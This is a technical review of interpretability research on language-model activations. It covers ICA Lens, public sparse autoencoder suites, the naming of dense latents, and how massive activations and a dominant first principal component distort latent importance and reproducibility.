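Larger dictionaries also make some naming errors harder to catch. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high auto-interpretation score even though it is too broad. They expect this problem to worsen as features become rarer and more specific, because a fair test then needs many near misses, which random text seldom contains.

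### Public dictionaries for current open models

Most researchers now start from dictionaries that others have trained. The suite by McDougall and colleagues covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen models. He, Wang and colleagues describe another suite for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), but had not released the weights when they published.

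| Language models | Year | Latents per dictionary | Active latents per token | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 2025 | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | 2026 | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | TopK |
| Qwen3 instruction-tuned, 1.7B | 2026 | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 | JumpReLU |

He et al. found that for the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, the 65,000-latent dictionary preserved the model's performance less reliably than the 16,000-latent one. They suspect that the larger dictionary splits stable features into less consistent pieces. Doubling the number of active latents barely changed the share of variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions, so one measure of accuracy can improve while the other barely changes.

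The average activation density is the number of latents active per token divided by the size of the dictionary. It is about 1% or less for every dictionary in the table, whereas the dimensions of Faruqui and colleagues' sparse word vectors were active on 9% of words. A dictionary with a low average can still contain a few very dense latents. If a dictionary has 32,000 latents and 100 are active per token, 20 of them could be active on every token, with the other 80 drawn from the remaining 31,980.

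McDougall and colleagues added a penalty aimed at dense latents. An aggressive version eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. However, the penalty changes only the dictionary, so if the language model itself carries a dense signal, the autoencoder has to spread it over many sparser latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

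## Can ICA make language-model activations readable without a larger dictionary?

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train. Google trained each autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its suite for Gemma 2, on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole suite took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. In June 2026, Liu and Han asked how much researchers could read in activations without training an autoencoder. Their method, ICA Lens, whitens the activations at one layer and rotates the axes to make the activations' values along them as non-Gaussian as possible. It needs only one million activations per layer and returns at most one component per dimension.

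They applied it to every layer of three open models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base), using random token positions from a mixed collection of documents. They also applied it to each model's input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the model processes any context.

The small sample reduces the compute the method needs but limits which features it can find. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would appear only about ten times in a million activations.

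### Getting the algorithm to settle

Liu and Han argue that earlier work underrated ICA. Cunningham and colleagues' baseline used a standard implementation of FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, which often fails on language-model activations. A few tokens have extremely long activation vectors, which distort the whitening step. A token whose activation is 100 times as long as usual counts 10,000 times as much in the covariances used for whitening. A few components may also keep changing long after the rest have converged, and the standard convergence rule then rejects the entire layer.

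ICA Lens makes three changes:

- It divides each activation by its length, so that every token counts equally.
- If some components are still moving when the iteration limit is reached, it accepts the layer as long as 95% have settled. It keeps the others but flags them as unstable.
- If the layer still fails, it halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16.

With a million activations, the first two changes together raised the number of GPT-2's 12 layers accepted at the first attempt from 2 to 10. Normalising alone raised it to 8, and the 95% rule alone raised it to 6.

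However, a component can settle without being real. With only 1,000 activations for GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the normalised fits settled in 9 layers even under the strict rule. "Stable" here means that a component stopped moving within one run, which is weaker than finding it again in a second run.

Normalising discards the activation's length. It also makes each source's score depend on the others, because a strong source lengthens the vector, and dividing by that length shrinks the other sources' scores. The mixing is then no longer exactly linear, although the theory behind ICA requires it to be.

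Reducing the number of components matters most for Gemma. Its activations have 2,304 dimensions, but none of the 47 components that Liu and Han randomly sampled from its layers is numbered above 890. If every layer had all 2,304 components, about 60% of the sample should have higher numbers. Most Gemma layers therefore probably settled only with 1,152 components or fewer, so the method left out part of the space. The later release *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* has all 2,304 components in every layer, but every fit ran for exactly 50 iterations, which suggests that the fits stopped at a fixed limit whether or not the components had settled.

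### How heavy-tailed are the components?

Liu and Han measured excess kurtosis for three kinds of direction on the same normalised activations. ICA components usually had even higher values than the decoder directions of public sparse autoencoders, while the values for random directions were close to zero. The high values confirm that the algorithm worked as intended, but they aren't independent evidence that the components mean anything, because ICA searches for this property.

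The comparison also puts sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage, because it projects activations onto the autoencoders' decoder directions, which are writing directions, but uses reading directions for the ICA components. An autoencoder's own encoder and threshold would remove much of the interference that makes a raw projection look Gaussian.

The kurtosis of individual components varies widely. In a random sample of 50 components per model, the median was about 24 for GPT-2, 17 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen. An on-off signal that is active on about 4% of tokens has an excess kurtosis in this range. The typical ICA component is therefore much sparser than the 10% cut-off for dense latents.

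### How much preceding text does a component need?

A component can be heavy-tailed because it responds to a single rare word or to a rare kind of passage. To tell these apart, Liu and Han introduced the effective receptive field. This is the number of tokens, counting back from the target token, that the model needs as input for the component to respond as it did with the full text.

They find the token where the component has its largest absolute score, then collect every token where the score has the same sign and is more than half as large. This usually gives about 20 examples. For each one, they run the model on the target token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to 11. They stop when the component is among the 15 strongest at the target token and has the right sign. The measure is the average number of tokens needed, counting examples that never succeed as 11.

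A GPT-2 component for the word "after" needs 1 token, while a Gemma component that is active when the text refers back to one of two recently introduced alternatives needs 8.6. Most components in early layers depend only on the target token or a few tokens before it. Components that need the most text are often most common in the middle layers, and even the last layers have many components for single words.

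Components with higher kurtosis tend to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. Liu and Han suggest this helps explain why Cunningham and colleagues found somewhat better auto-interpretation scores for features with high kurtosis. If a feature responds to one word, its top examples all contain that word, so the pattern is easy for people and language models to identify. If it depends on text from a paragraph earlier, the top examples may look unrelated.

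This explanation is plausible, but part of the correlation may come from how the measure works. Components with very high kurtosis have very high peak scores, so they can lose most of their strength when the text is cut and still rank among the top 15. Cutting the text also moves the target token to the start of the document. Some ICA components respond to early positions, and these could push others out of the top 15. *Future projects*, a list of open questions on the project's website, calls the measure a heuristic and proposes comparing other criteria for recovery.

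### Naming 150 random components

To find out how many components people can name, Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each model, including its embeddings. Expert annotators looked at each component's top examples, and at weaker ones if the pattern was unclear. They proposed a label, wrote prompts that should or shouldn't activate the component, and revised the label until it matched the results.

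| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 150 components, 142 got a label, and 127 of these labels were high-confidence. The annotators judged that 54 components responded mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Others responded to letters, sentence structure, topics or earlier parts of the text.

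For example, the "after" component from the first layer of GPT-2 scores −22.4 on "after" in the prompt "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", and is the strongest component on that token. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so a large negative score counts as strong activation. The component responds just as strongly in "The puppy ran after the ball", where "after" has a different meaning. Replacing "after" with "when" in the first sentence changes the score to −1.0, and replacing it with "through" in the second changes it to +1.5.

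The component therefore responds to "after" in both senses, not to time words or sentences about puppies in general. But neither control replaces "after" with a close synonym such as "following", which would be a harder test of whether the component tracks the word or one of its meanings.

A topic label is harder to test. One GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scores 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon, and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. Sentence structure can't explain the difference, but the two sentences differ in both topic and vocabulary, so the component could be responding to gaming words rather than the topic.

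### How strong is the audit?

A second expert checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new prompts, and found 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. The expert also made many of the labels narrower. For example, "Scientific research, citation" became the full stop at the end of a title in a reference list.

This check wasn't blind, because the second expert saw the original label before writing the prompts. It would have been more convincing if the expert had used prompts written by someone who didn't know the label, or had tried to tell the right label from a plausible wrong one. Liu and Han describe the annotators only as experts.

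The audit's lack of a control group is a more serious problem. The annotators didn't label principal components, random directions or sparse autoencoder latents under the same protocol. This matters because Shafran and colleagues found that people rarely answered "no pattern" even for axes that a rotation could have replaced. Prompt tests are more demanding than that question, so I still expect random directions to do much worse than 127 out of 150, but we can't tell from the audit how much worse.

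The annotators also labelled only the side of each component with the strongest example, so the success rate applies to that side alone. The other 150 sides could be readable, empty or mixed. Labelling only the stronger side is reasonable, because Musil and Mareček expected only one side of each word-vector component to be readable.

Components with low kurtosis, a sign of dense activation, were harder to label. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, close to a Gaussian's or below it. Six of these got no label, three got a low-confidence label and one got a high-confidence label. Of the other 140, 126 got a high-confidence label.

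One of the failures, in GPT-2's third layer, has an excess kurtosis of −1.1, the same as an on-or-off signal that is active on about 29% of tokens. Perhaps such components track something real that is present too often for top examples to reveal. They could also be arbitrary, since ICA has to fill the remaining dimensions with some axes and can't determine the right ones if the data there are nearly Gaussian. Either way, the high success rate mostly applies to sparse directions.

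### Probing and perturbation

Liu and Han also ran two tests from *SAEBench*, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation. They split every component into a positive and a negative side, which gives up to 1,536 features for GPT-2.

Sparse probing tests a classifier that uses only a few features. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA's accuracy was competitive with that of public sparse autoencoders and consistently higher than PCA's. ICA also beat ITDA, which builds a dictionary with little training.

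ICA's result against PCA is the best evidence here that rotation helps. If both methods start from the same activations and keep every dimension, a classifier that uses all the components has the same information with either method. Only the choice of axes determines how much of that information is in the first few components.

ICA's smaller dictionary doesn't explain why it does well. At one Gemma layer, Liu and Han also tested Matryoshka autoencoders, whose dictionaries are nested so that researchers can use only the first part. These smaller dictionaries scored below ICA.

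In targeted probe perturbation, ICA scored higher than public sparse autoencoders when the test removed a small or medium number of features. When it removed more, the autoencoders matched ICA and could outscore it. Liu and Han note on the project's website that unintended effects rise when the test removes 500 features. In GPT-2, that is about a third of the ICA features but less than 2% of the autoencoder's latents.

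It is unclear how much of ICA's advantage comes from non-Gaussian axes, because the perturbation test had no PCA or random-rotation baseline, and any compact set of axes puts more of the activation into each feature than a dictionary of 30,000 latents does. Liu and Han acknowledge Chanin's warning that the score depends on the benchmark's settings. They also report the intended and unintended effects separately, so readers can see whether a high score comes just from editing more.

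### Do the two methods find the same directions?

Liu and Han compared each ICA component's writing direction with the decoder directions of a public sparse autoencoder and found the closest match by absolute cosine. Most matches were moderate. Among the audited components, the median cosine was 0.44 for GPT-2, 0.43 for Gemma and 0.42 for Qwen, or an angle of about 65 degrees.

These cosines are well above chance, though they look low. A random direction in GPT-2's space would typically have a best match of about 0.15 among 30,000 other random directions, and one in Gemma's larger space would have a best match of about 0.09 among 16,000. The weakest matches in the sample, at 0.10 and 0.09, are therefore no better than chance. The strongest were 0.75 for GPT-2, 0.73 for Gemma and 0.68 for Qwen.

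Two directions can respond to the same thing even when their cosine is only moderate. The "after" component has a cosine of only 0.44 with its nearest latent, yet that latent is the most active in the dictionary on the component's top example. But for the weakest match in each model, the nearest latent is inactive.

Comparing the two methods can also expose bad labels. Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing features, labelled one Gemma latent as positive affirmations and encouragement. Its nearest ICA component was labelled "female-centered narrative", so Liu and Han tested the latent on sentences about people's hobbies. Its value was 99.5 for a woman who likes books, travel and beauty, 77 for a man with the same interests, and 41 for a man who likes cars, football and video games. "Encouragement" doesn't explain these differences, and "female" is only partly right, because changing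 the hobbies lowered the value more than changing the pronoun did.

The two methods also differ in how activity spreads over a sentence. In a sentence about visiting a bank, the strongest autoencoder latents in GPT-2 mostly peaked on a single token or a short span. One ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", so "financial context" describes it better than any single word. Such broad components may be more likely in a compact set of axes because there are too few for each word to have its own.

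### Later fits and other rotations

Liu has since published fits for a larger model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and a fit of Qwen 3.5 2B on chat conversations, both on Hugging Face. Neuronpedia included ICA Lens among its community releases in November 2026. These releases make the method easier to check, but they don't include a repeat of the audit by independent annotators. According to *Future projects*, the current software loads all the activations into memory, which becomes limiting for models with 27 billion parameters. The same list leaves open whether editing ICA components can steer a model outside benchmark tests.

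*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses rotations to compare small transformers trained on the same task from different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed the others' activations less accurately than always predicting the average activation would. After a single rotation aligned the activations, the same autoencoder explained about 98% of the variance, so the models had learned nearly the same structure along different axes. If this holds for larger models, a direction's name could carry over from one training run to another, but only after someone finds the rotation between them.

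*Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) selects a small subspace of word vectors that predicts some outcome, then rotates its axes with varimax. The statistical test applies to the subspace as a whole, so it gives no separate support to any one rotated axis. In a simulation with two known signals, the second rotated axis helped predict the outcome but matched the second signal hardly better than a random direction would. An axis can therefore help prediction even if naming it after the true signal would be wrong.

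## Which sparse autoencoder latents stay dense, and can they be named?

Most of the ICA components that annotators failed to label showed signs of dense activity. Many sparse autoencoders also contain a few latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and it is usually hard to tell what they respond to.

Although dense latents are a small part of the dictionary, they make up a large share of the latents active on each token. Sun and colleagues give figures for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that imply slightly more than 100 dense latents out of 16,384. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so an average of at least ten are active per token.

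### Should training remove them?

Under the usual L0 penalty, one latent active on half of all tokens costs as much as fifty latents that are each active on 1%. In research notes from Google DeepMind published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a second term that grows with the square of the density:

penalty = Σᵢ ( *p*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ² / *p*₀ )

Here *p*ᵢ is the density of latent *i*, and *p*₀ is the density above which the second term is larger than the first. With *p*₀ = 0.1, the latent that is active on half of all tokens adds 3 to the penalty, while the fifty sparse latents together add 0.55.

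In tests on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, the new penalty removed nearly all the dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

To find out whether the remaining latents were easier to interpret, Smith and colleagues weighted each latent's auto-interpretation score by its density. An unweighted average can be misleading because a dictionary with 100,000 latents for specific word pairs would score very well even if it also had 2,000 uninterpretable dense latents that did most of the reconstruction. The weighted scores tended to be higher with the new penalty than with the standard one. In every dictionary, denser latents had lower scores on average, although some were still interpretable.

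However, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing dense latents is a good idea. The latents might represent something meaningful that nobody has interpreted yet, or the penalty might split them into sparser latents that are equally hard to interpret. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the note that describes the penalty, objected that such splitting could make the dictionary less faithful to the model even as the scores improve. One of the researchers replied that this was quite plausible.

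In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its own input. They found plausible interpretations for six, including content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence could end. They would have expected a transcoder with 30 million features to split the dense ones into sparser features. Because it didn't, they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. They present these results as preliminary and don't report testing the interpretations on new text.

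Rajamanoharan contributed to both sides of this dispute, having worked on the penalty and co-written Sun and colleagues' paper, which argues against removing dense latents this way.

### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are only a by-product of training, in which case they should appear regardless of what the activations contain. They trained a TopK autoencoder at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then removed each activation's component in that subspace and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. For comparison, they trained another after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents.

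The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents than the comparison autoencoder, which still had many. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps, so training for longer didn't reduce it.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the residual stream, but weaker evidence that each one represents a real dense feature. Sun and colleagues matched the two removed subspaces by number of latents but not by variance. An autoencoder might use dense latents for any high-variance direction, including one that mixes many sparse features, and removing the dense subspace would remove those directions too. Removing a comparison subspace with equal variance would help rule this out.

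Sun's earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn nearly the same dense subspace but different individual dense latents within it.

### Two latents for one line

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions, which Sun and colleagues call antipodal. Suppose a model uses one direction to track how far it is through a sentence, with negative values near the beginning and positive values near the end. Latent activations can't be negative, so a single latent pointing along this direction would miss the first half of every sentence. A second latent pointing the other way covers that half. Each latent is active on about half of all tokens, and the two are never active together.

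They gave each latent *i* a score based on its best partner *j*:

*s*ᵢ = maxⱼ ( cosine of encoder directions × cosine of decoder directions )

If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also held in an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B and in GPT-2, with both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

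*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why dense latents form opposite pairs. In the case it solves, the best dictionary uses one latent for a sparse variable and two opposite latents for a dense one. The paper also raises the possibility that two latents are not always enough, since a small cluster of very high values might justify a separate one. According to the paper, Sun and colleagues found that the pairs disappear when latents can take negative values.

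Chen and Batson found no such pairs in their transcoder. Their feature for places where a sentence is unlikely to end had a cosine similarity of only −0.14 with their feature for places where a sentence could end. They explain that a transcoder's features represent computations, and two features with opposite meanings need not have opposite effects.

A pair of opposite latents needs one name for the whole line, such as "position in the sentence". This is easiest when the two ends have opposite meanings, but they may often lack them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains autoencoders whose latents can be positive or negative. In a blinded audit, judges rarely found nameable opposite meanings at the two ends of a latent, although changing the latent's value in opposite directions had opposite effects on the model. The audit covered latents in general, so dense ones might have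 nameable opposite meanings more often.

### Position and content words

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B into classes, using an automated test for each.

Some latents track position. To find them, Sun and colleagues took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured how far each token was from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. They classified a latent as tracking position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text if the projection on its direction had a rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 with the corresponding distance. Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appear throughout the model.

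A correlation of 0.4 is low for a name that is supposed to predict activity, since it accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. But distance from a newline is only a rough measure of position in a paragraph. One latent in layer 5 was highly active at the beginning of paragraphs, and its activity didn't change when Sun and colleagues inserted newlines purely for formatting. This result fits "position in the paragraph" better than the look-alike name "distance from the last newline", which would have predicted a change.

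Sentence and paragraph position are harder to tell apart, because paragraphs usually end with a full stop. Latents that correlate with one tend to correlate with the other, and some may mix the two signals.

Another class responds to content words, which Sun and colleagues call "meaningful words". They recorded the dense latents' activity on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with each word labeled by part of speech. Single categories such as verbs didn't predict the activity well. A broad group of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted it better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. An AUC of 0.8 could mean, for example, that content words make up 80% of the tokens on which a latent is active and 20% of those on which it is inactive.

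"Content words" is therefore a real but imprecise name. Sun and colleagues chose the broad group after seeing the narrower ones fail, which makes the result slightly less convincing. However, Chen and Batson used a different method on a different model and also named one of their densest features "content words".

The name "content-word latent" is only approximate. In layer 2, one latent is active on content words, and its opposite is active on function words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns. Sun and colleagues count proper nouns as content words, so their category doesn't match the split between the two latents.

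### Latents that act on the output

In the last layer, many dense latents are easier to understand from their effect on the next token than from the text that activates them.

The simplest dense latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then listed the 100 tokens each latent raised most and the 100 it lowered most. A latent qualified if at least 90 tokens in either list began with the same character. In layer 25, 114 latents qualified, including 21 dense ones, which are about 20% of the dense latents in that layer.

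One latent for the letter R is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Far fewer than 16% of English words begin with R, so the latent must often be active when the next word begins with something else. "Begins with R" accurately describes the tokens the latent affects but is probably a poor guide to when it is active. Sun and colleagues don't report how well the letter predicts activity. Other latents are more specific and much sparser, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that is active on 0.6% of tokens.

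A second class writes mainly to directions that have little effect on the unembedding matrix's output. Sun and colleagues used SVD to find the ten directions with the smallest singular values, then measured what share of each latent's encoder direction lay in the space they span. This share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of the latents in layer 25. Three quarters of the rest were dense, and these made up 40% of all the dense latents in the layer.

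These latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and the tokens whose scores they raise are mostly fragments that rarely appeared in training. But a direction that the unembedding matrix filters out can still affect the output through normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before the model computes the final scores. If one part of the vector gets longer, the rescaling shrinks every other part.

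For example, suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 1, the ignored part has length 0, and one token's score is 2 points higher than the only other token's. The model gives the higher-scoring token a probability of 88%. If the ignored part grows to length 1.73, the whole vector has length 2. Rescaling the vector to length 1 then halves the part that affects the scores, so the token's lead falls to 1 point and its probability to 73%, though it remains the most likely token.

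Sun and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 2B uses this mechanism. They removed the information along each latent's direction and measured the change in entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Some of these latents had much larger effects than 50 randomly chosen ones. Removing one pair of opposite latents lowered the entropy, as expected under this mechanism. The effect was much smaller when they kept the rescaling factor fixed. The pair's combined activation also correlated strongly with entropy.

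"The model's uncertainty" is probably the best-supported name for any of these dense directions, since it predicts both when the pair is active and what happens when it is removed. Top examples would have been unlikely to suggest this name, because it describes the state of the model's prediction rather than a property of the text. The name doesn't fit the whole class, since removing some of the other latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues can only speculate about what those latents do.

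### Latents whose topic changes with the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers are active on long stretches of text. Such a latent often seems to have a clear and specific meaning within a single text, but it has a different meaning in another text.

| Pair | Text | One latent | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009 | Casino | Facts about the casino | Looking for a buyer |
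| | Healthcare | Healthcare | A press conference |
| Layer 13, latents 15275 and 11449 | Podcast | Children's mental health | The podcast itself |
| | Restaurant chain | Promotions | Financial measures |

Sun and colleagues suggest that these pairs track which idea in a text is currently active. They call this context binding. A pronoun works similarly, since "she" can refer to a different person in each text.

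They tested this by steering Gemma 2 2B. They gave it a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the passages on which each latent in a pair was active. The model then continued the text three times: unsteered, steered towards the first latent, and steered towards the second. To steer, they removed both latents' directions from the activation and added one back at twice the strength it had reached in that text. A second language model labelled each continuation as closer to the first latent's passages, closer to the second's, or unclear.

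Sun and colleagues counted how often steering changed the verdict and what share of those changes were in the intended direction. They classified a pair as context-binding if that share was more than 75%. If steering had no consistent effect, we would expect a share of roughly 50%. The layer 13 pair in the table scored 81.5%.

The judge's verdicts depended heavily on where the example passages came from. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The steered continuations therefore matched what a latent stood for in that text, but the judge could recognise little in common with what it stood for elsewhere.

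Descriptions written by a language model have the same problem. When given five examples from a single text, it described latent 7541 as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. When given examples from another text, it described the same latent as references to the *Beautiful Creatures* books. Five examples from different texts led to descriptions such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", which are too vague to predict much.

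The latents could still have a fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise. For example, if a latent always tracked the main subject of a text and its opposite tracked side issues, steering would bring up different topics in different texts even though the latent's meaning never changed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also point out that descriptions of any latent may be too specific when all the examples come from one text. Running the same comparison on sparse latents with well-established names would help, because their share of unclear verdicts should rise much less if context binding is the right explanation.

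If context binding is right, no fixed list of topics can name these directions. "Whichever idea is currently active" describes what a pair does, but a reader can't use it to predict which passages of a new text will activate which latent. A fairer test would be to show a judge the first half of a text with the activations marked, then ask the judge to predict the activations in the second half. This would check whether a latent keeps its meaning within a text.

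### PC1 and the unexplained latents

At least one pair of dense latents in each autoencoder reconstructs the direction with the most variance, as PCA does. Sun and colleagues consistently found two opposite latents with cosines above 0.75 to PC1, and changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents neither removed them nor added many more. These latents had no obvious interpretation. The other dense latents had only a small share of their length in the top five principal components, so variance in those components can't explain most of them.

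The classes cover less than half of the dense latents, even with the PC1 pairs included. Sun and colleagues chose the cut-offs mainly for illustration, and some latents passed the tests for two classes. They did most of this work on Gemma 2 2B, with one dictionary size and sparsity setting per layer. They suspect that some of the unclassified latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, in which case no single name would describe them.

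Other dense latents may be mixtures of real dense signals. The sparsity penalty helps an autoencoder separate two sparse signals but does little to separate two dense ones. If two independent signals are each active on 1% of tokens, latents aligned with them have a combined density of 2%. Latents that mix them are both active whenever either signal is, for a combined density of about 4%, so the penalty is lower for the aligned latents. If both signals are present on every token, each uses one active latent from its pair at a time, and so does each mixture, so the penalty is the same either way. This is the rotation problem again, confined to the dense subspace. It would explain why that subspace is the same across random seeds while the latents within it are not.

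ICA could in principle choose the axes within the dense subspace if the signals there aren't Gaussian. For example, position in a text of fixed length takes every value equally often, so its excess kurtosis is −1.2. Sun and colleagues instead suggest designing autoencoders that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces, but researchers would still have to decide which directions in those subspaces to name.

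## What happens when one direction carries most of the variance?

The latents aligned with PC1 in Gemma 2 2B had no obvious interpretation. In many other models, PC1 is far more dominant and can account for more than 95% of the variance in a middle layer because of a handful of extremely large activation values. This distorts two common measurements, of how important each latent is and of how much of the activations a dictionary captures.

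### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. A short text produced about 40,000 entries at one layer, and at most four were massive. The massive entries were always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, while in some other models they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

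In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to a single layer, after which their direction is stable.

The four massive entries in LLaMA2-7B hardly vary with the text, but the model depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual averages instead made almost no difference, so they carry very little information about the text.

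Massive activations seem to help the model switch off attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that take information from earlier tokens. A head's weights on these tokens must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to take still has to put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how such heads attend to the first token, which contributes almost nothing to their output. Tokens that attract attention like this are called attention sinks. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalisation turns the tokens with massive activations into nearly constant vectors, which makes the sinks possible. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with a built-in alternative to a sink, it performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations.

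### From a few tokens to a dominant PC1

One very long vector is enough to create a dominant direction. Let *M* be the squared length of the longest activation in a text, and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest singular value σ₁ of the table of activations satisfies

σ₁² ≥ *M* + α*R*

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other activations line up with the longest one. If one token has an activation of length 100 and a hundred others have length 1, then *M* is 10,000 and *R* is 100. A single direction therefore accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length. The theorem applies to activations without the mean subtracted, but subtracting it makes little difference in this example.

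*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, examines how a dominant direction affects sparse autoencoders in ten models. In the middle layer, the first principal component (PC1) carried from 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

A direction can account for most of the variance without being active on many tokens. In GPT-2, PC1's share of the variance was 97%, but leaving out the first token of each text reduced it to 4%. Only 1.4% of tokens had unusually long activations, so PC1's large values occur far less often than the 10% cut-off for dense latents. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share was still 99.7% without the first token.

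### Why PC1 has no unique sparse decomposition

Suppose PC1 points along (1, 0, 0) and an activation has the value 100 on it and 0 elsewhere. The simplest dictionary has one latent pointing along PC1, with a value of 100. But two latents that point 60 degrees away from PC1, on opposite sides, can do equally well:

100 × (0.5, 0.87, 0) + 100 × (0.5, −0.87, 0) = (100, 0, 0)

The off-axis parts cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. Another pair, (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), also gives an exact reconstruction, as do infinitely many others at different angles. Each latent in the first pair has a cosine of only 0.25 with each latent in the second. If a TopK autoencoder allows at least two active latents, its reconstruction loss is the same for both pairs, so which one it learns can depend on the random initialization.

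Cancellation also makes each latent look important. Removing one latent from the first pair leaves (50, 87, 0) or (50, −87, 0). The squared error is about 10,000, the same as from removing both, and three quarters of it lies outside PC1.

Delisle and Tan found evidence of such cancellation in real dictionaries. For the 50 most important latents in four models, removing only the part of their contribution outside PC1 did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the latents entirely. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact, so most of the damage didn't come from losing PC1.

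### The most important latents recur least

Delisle and Tan measured how often latents recur across training runs. They trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents on five million tokens from Wikipedia, using different random seeds. They ranked latents by how much the language model's loss increased when they set each one to zero. They counted a latent as recurring if its cosine similarity to a latent from another run was at least 0.7.

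In seven of the ten models, the most important latents recurred less reliably than others, even though the model's behaviour depends on them most. In the five most affected models (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models), an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in a second run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 among 50 latents chosen at random.

The latents responsible are partly aligned with PC1. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 of these latents, about 1% of its active latents, and at most 2.6% of them recurred. Latents almost unrelated to PC1 recurred at the normal rate. A few dictionaries also had one or two latents closely aligned with PC1, and these recurred in every run.

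The size of the effect depends on how one measures importance. Setting a latent to zero is a drastic change if its value is usually huge. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced positive values with other positive values of the same latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. Ignoring the first token when ranking latents raised the figure for GPT-2 from 5.5% to 70%. The problem is therefore partly in the ranking, but it still matters because researchers often use such rankings to decide which latents to study and name.

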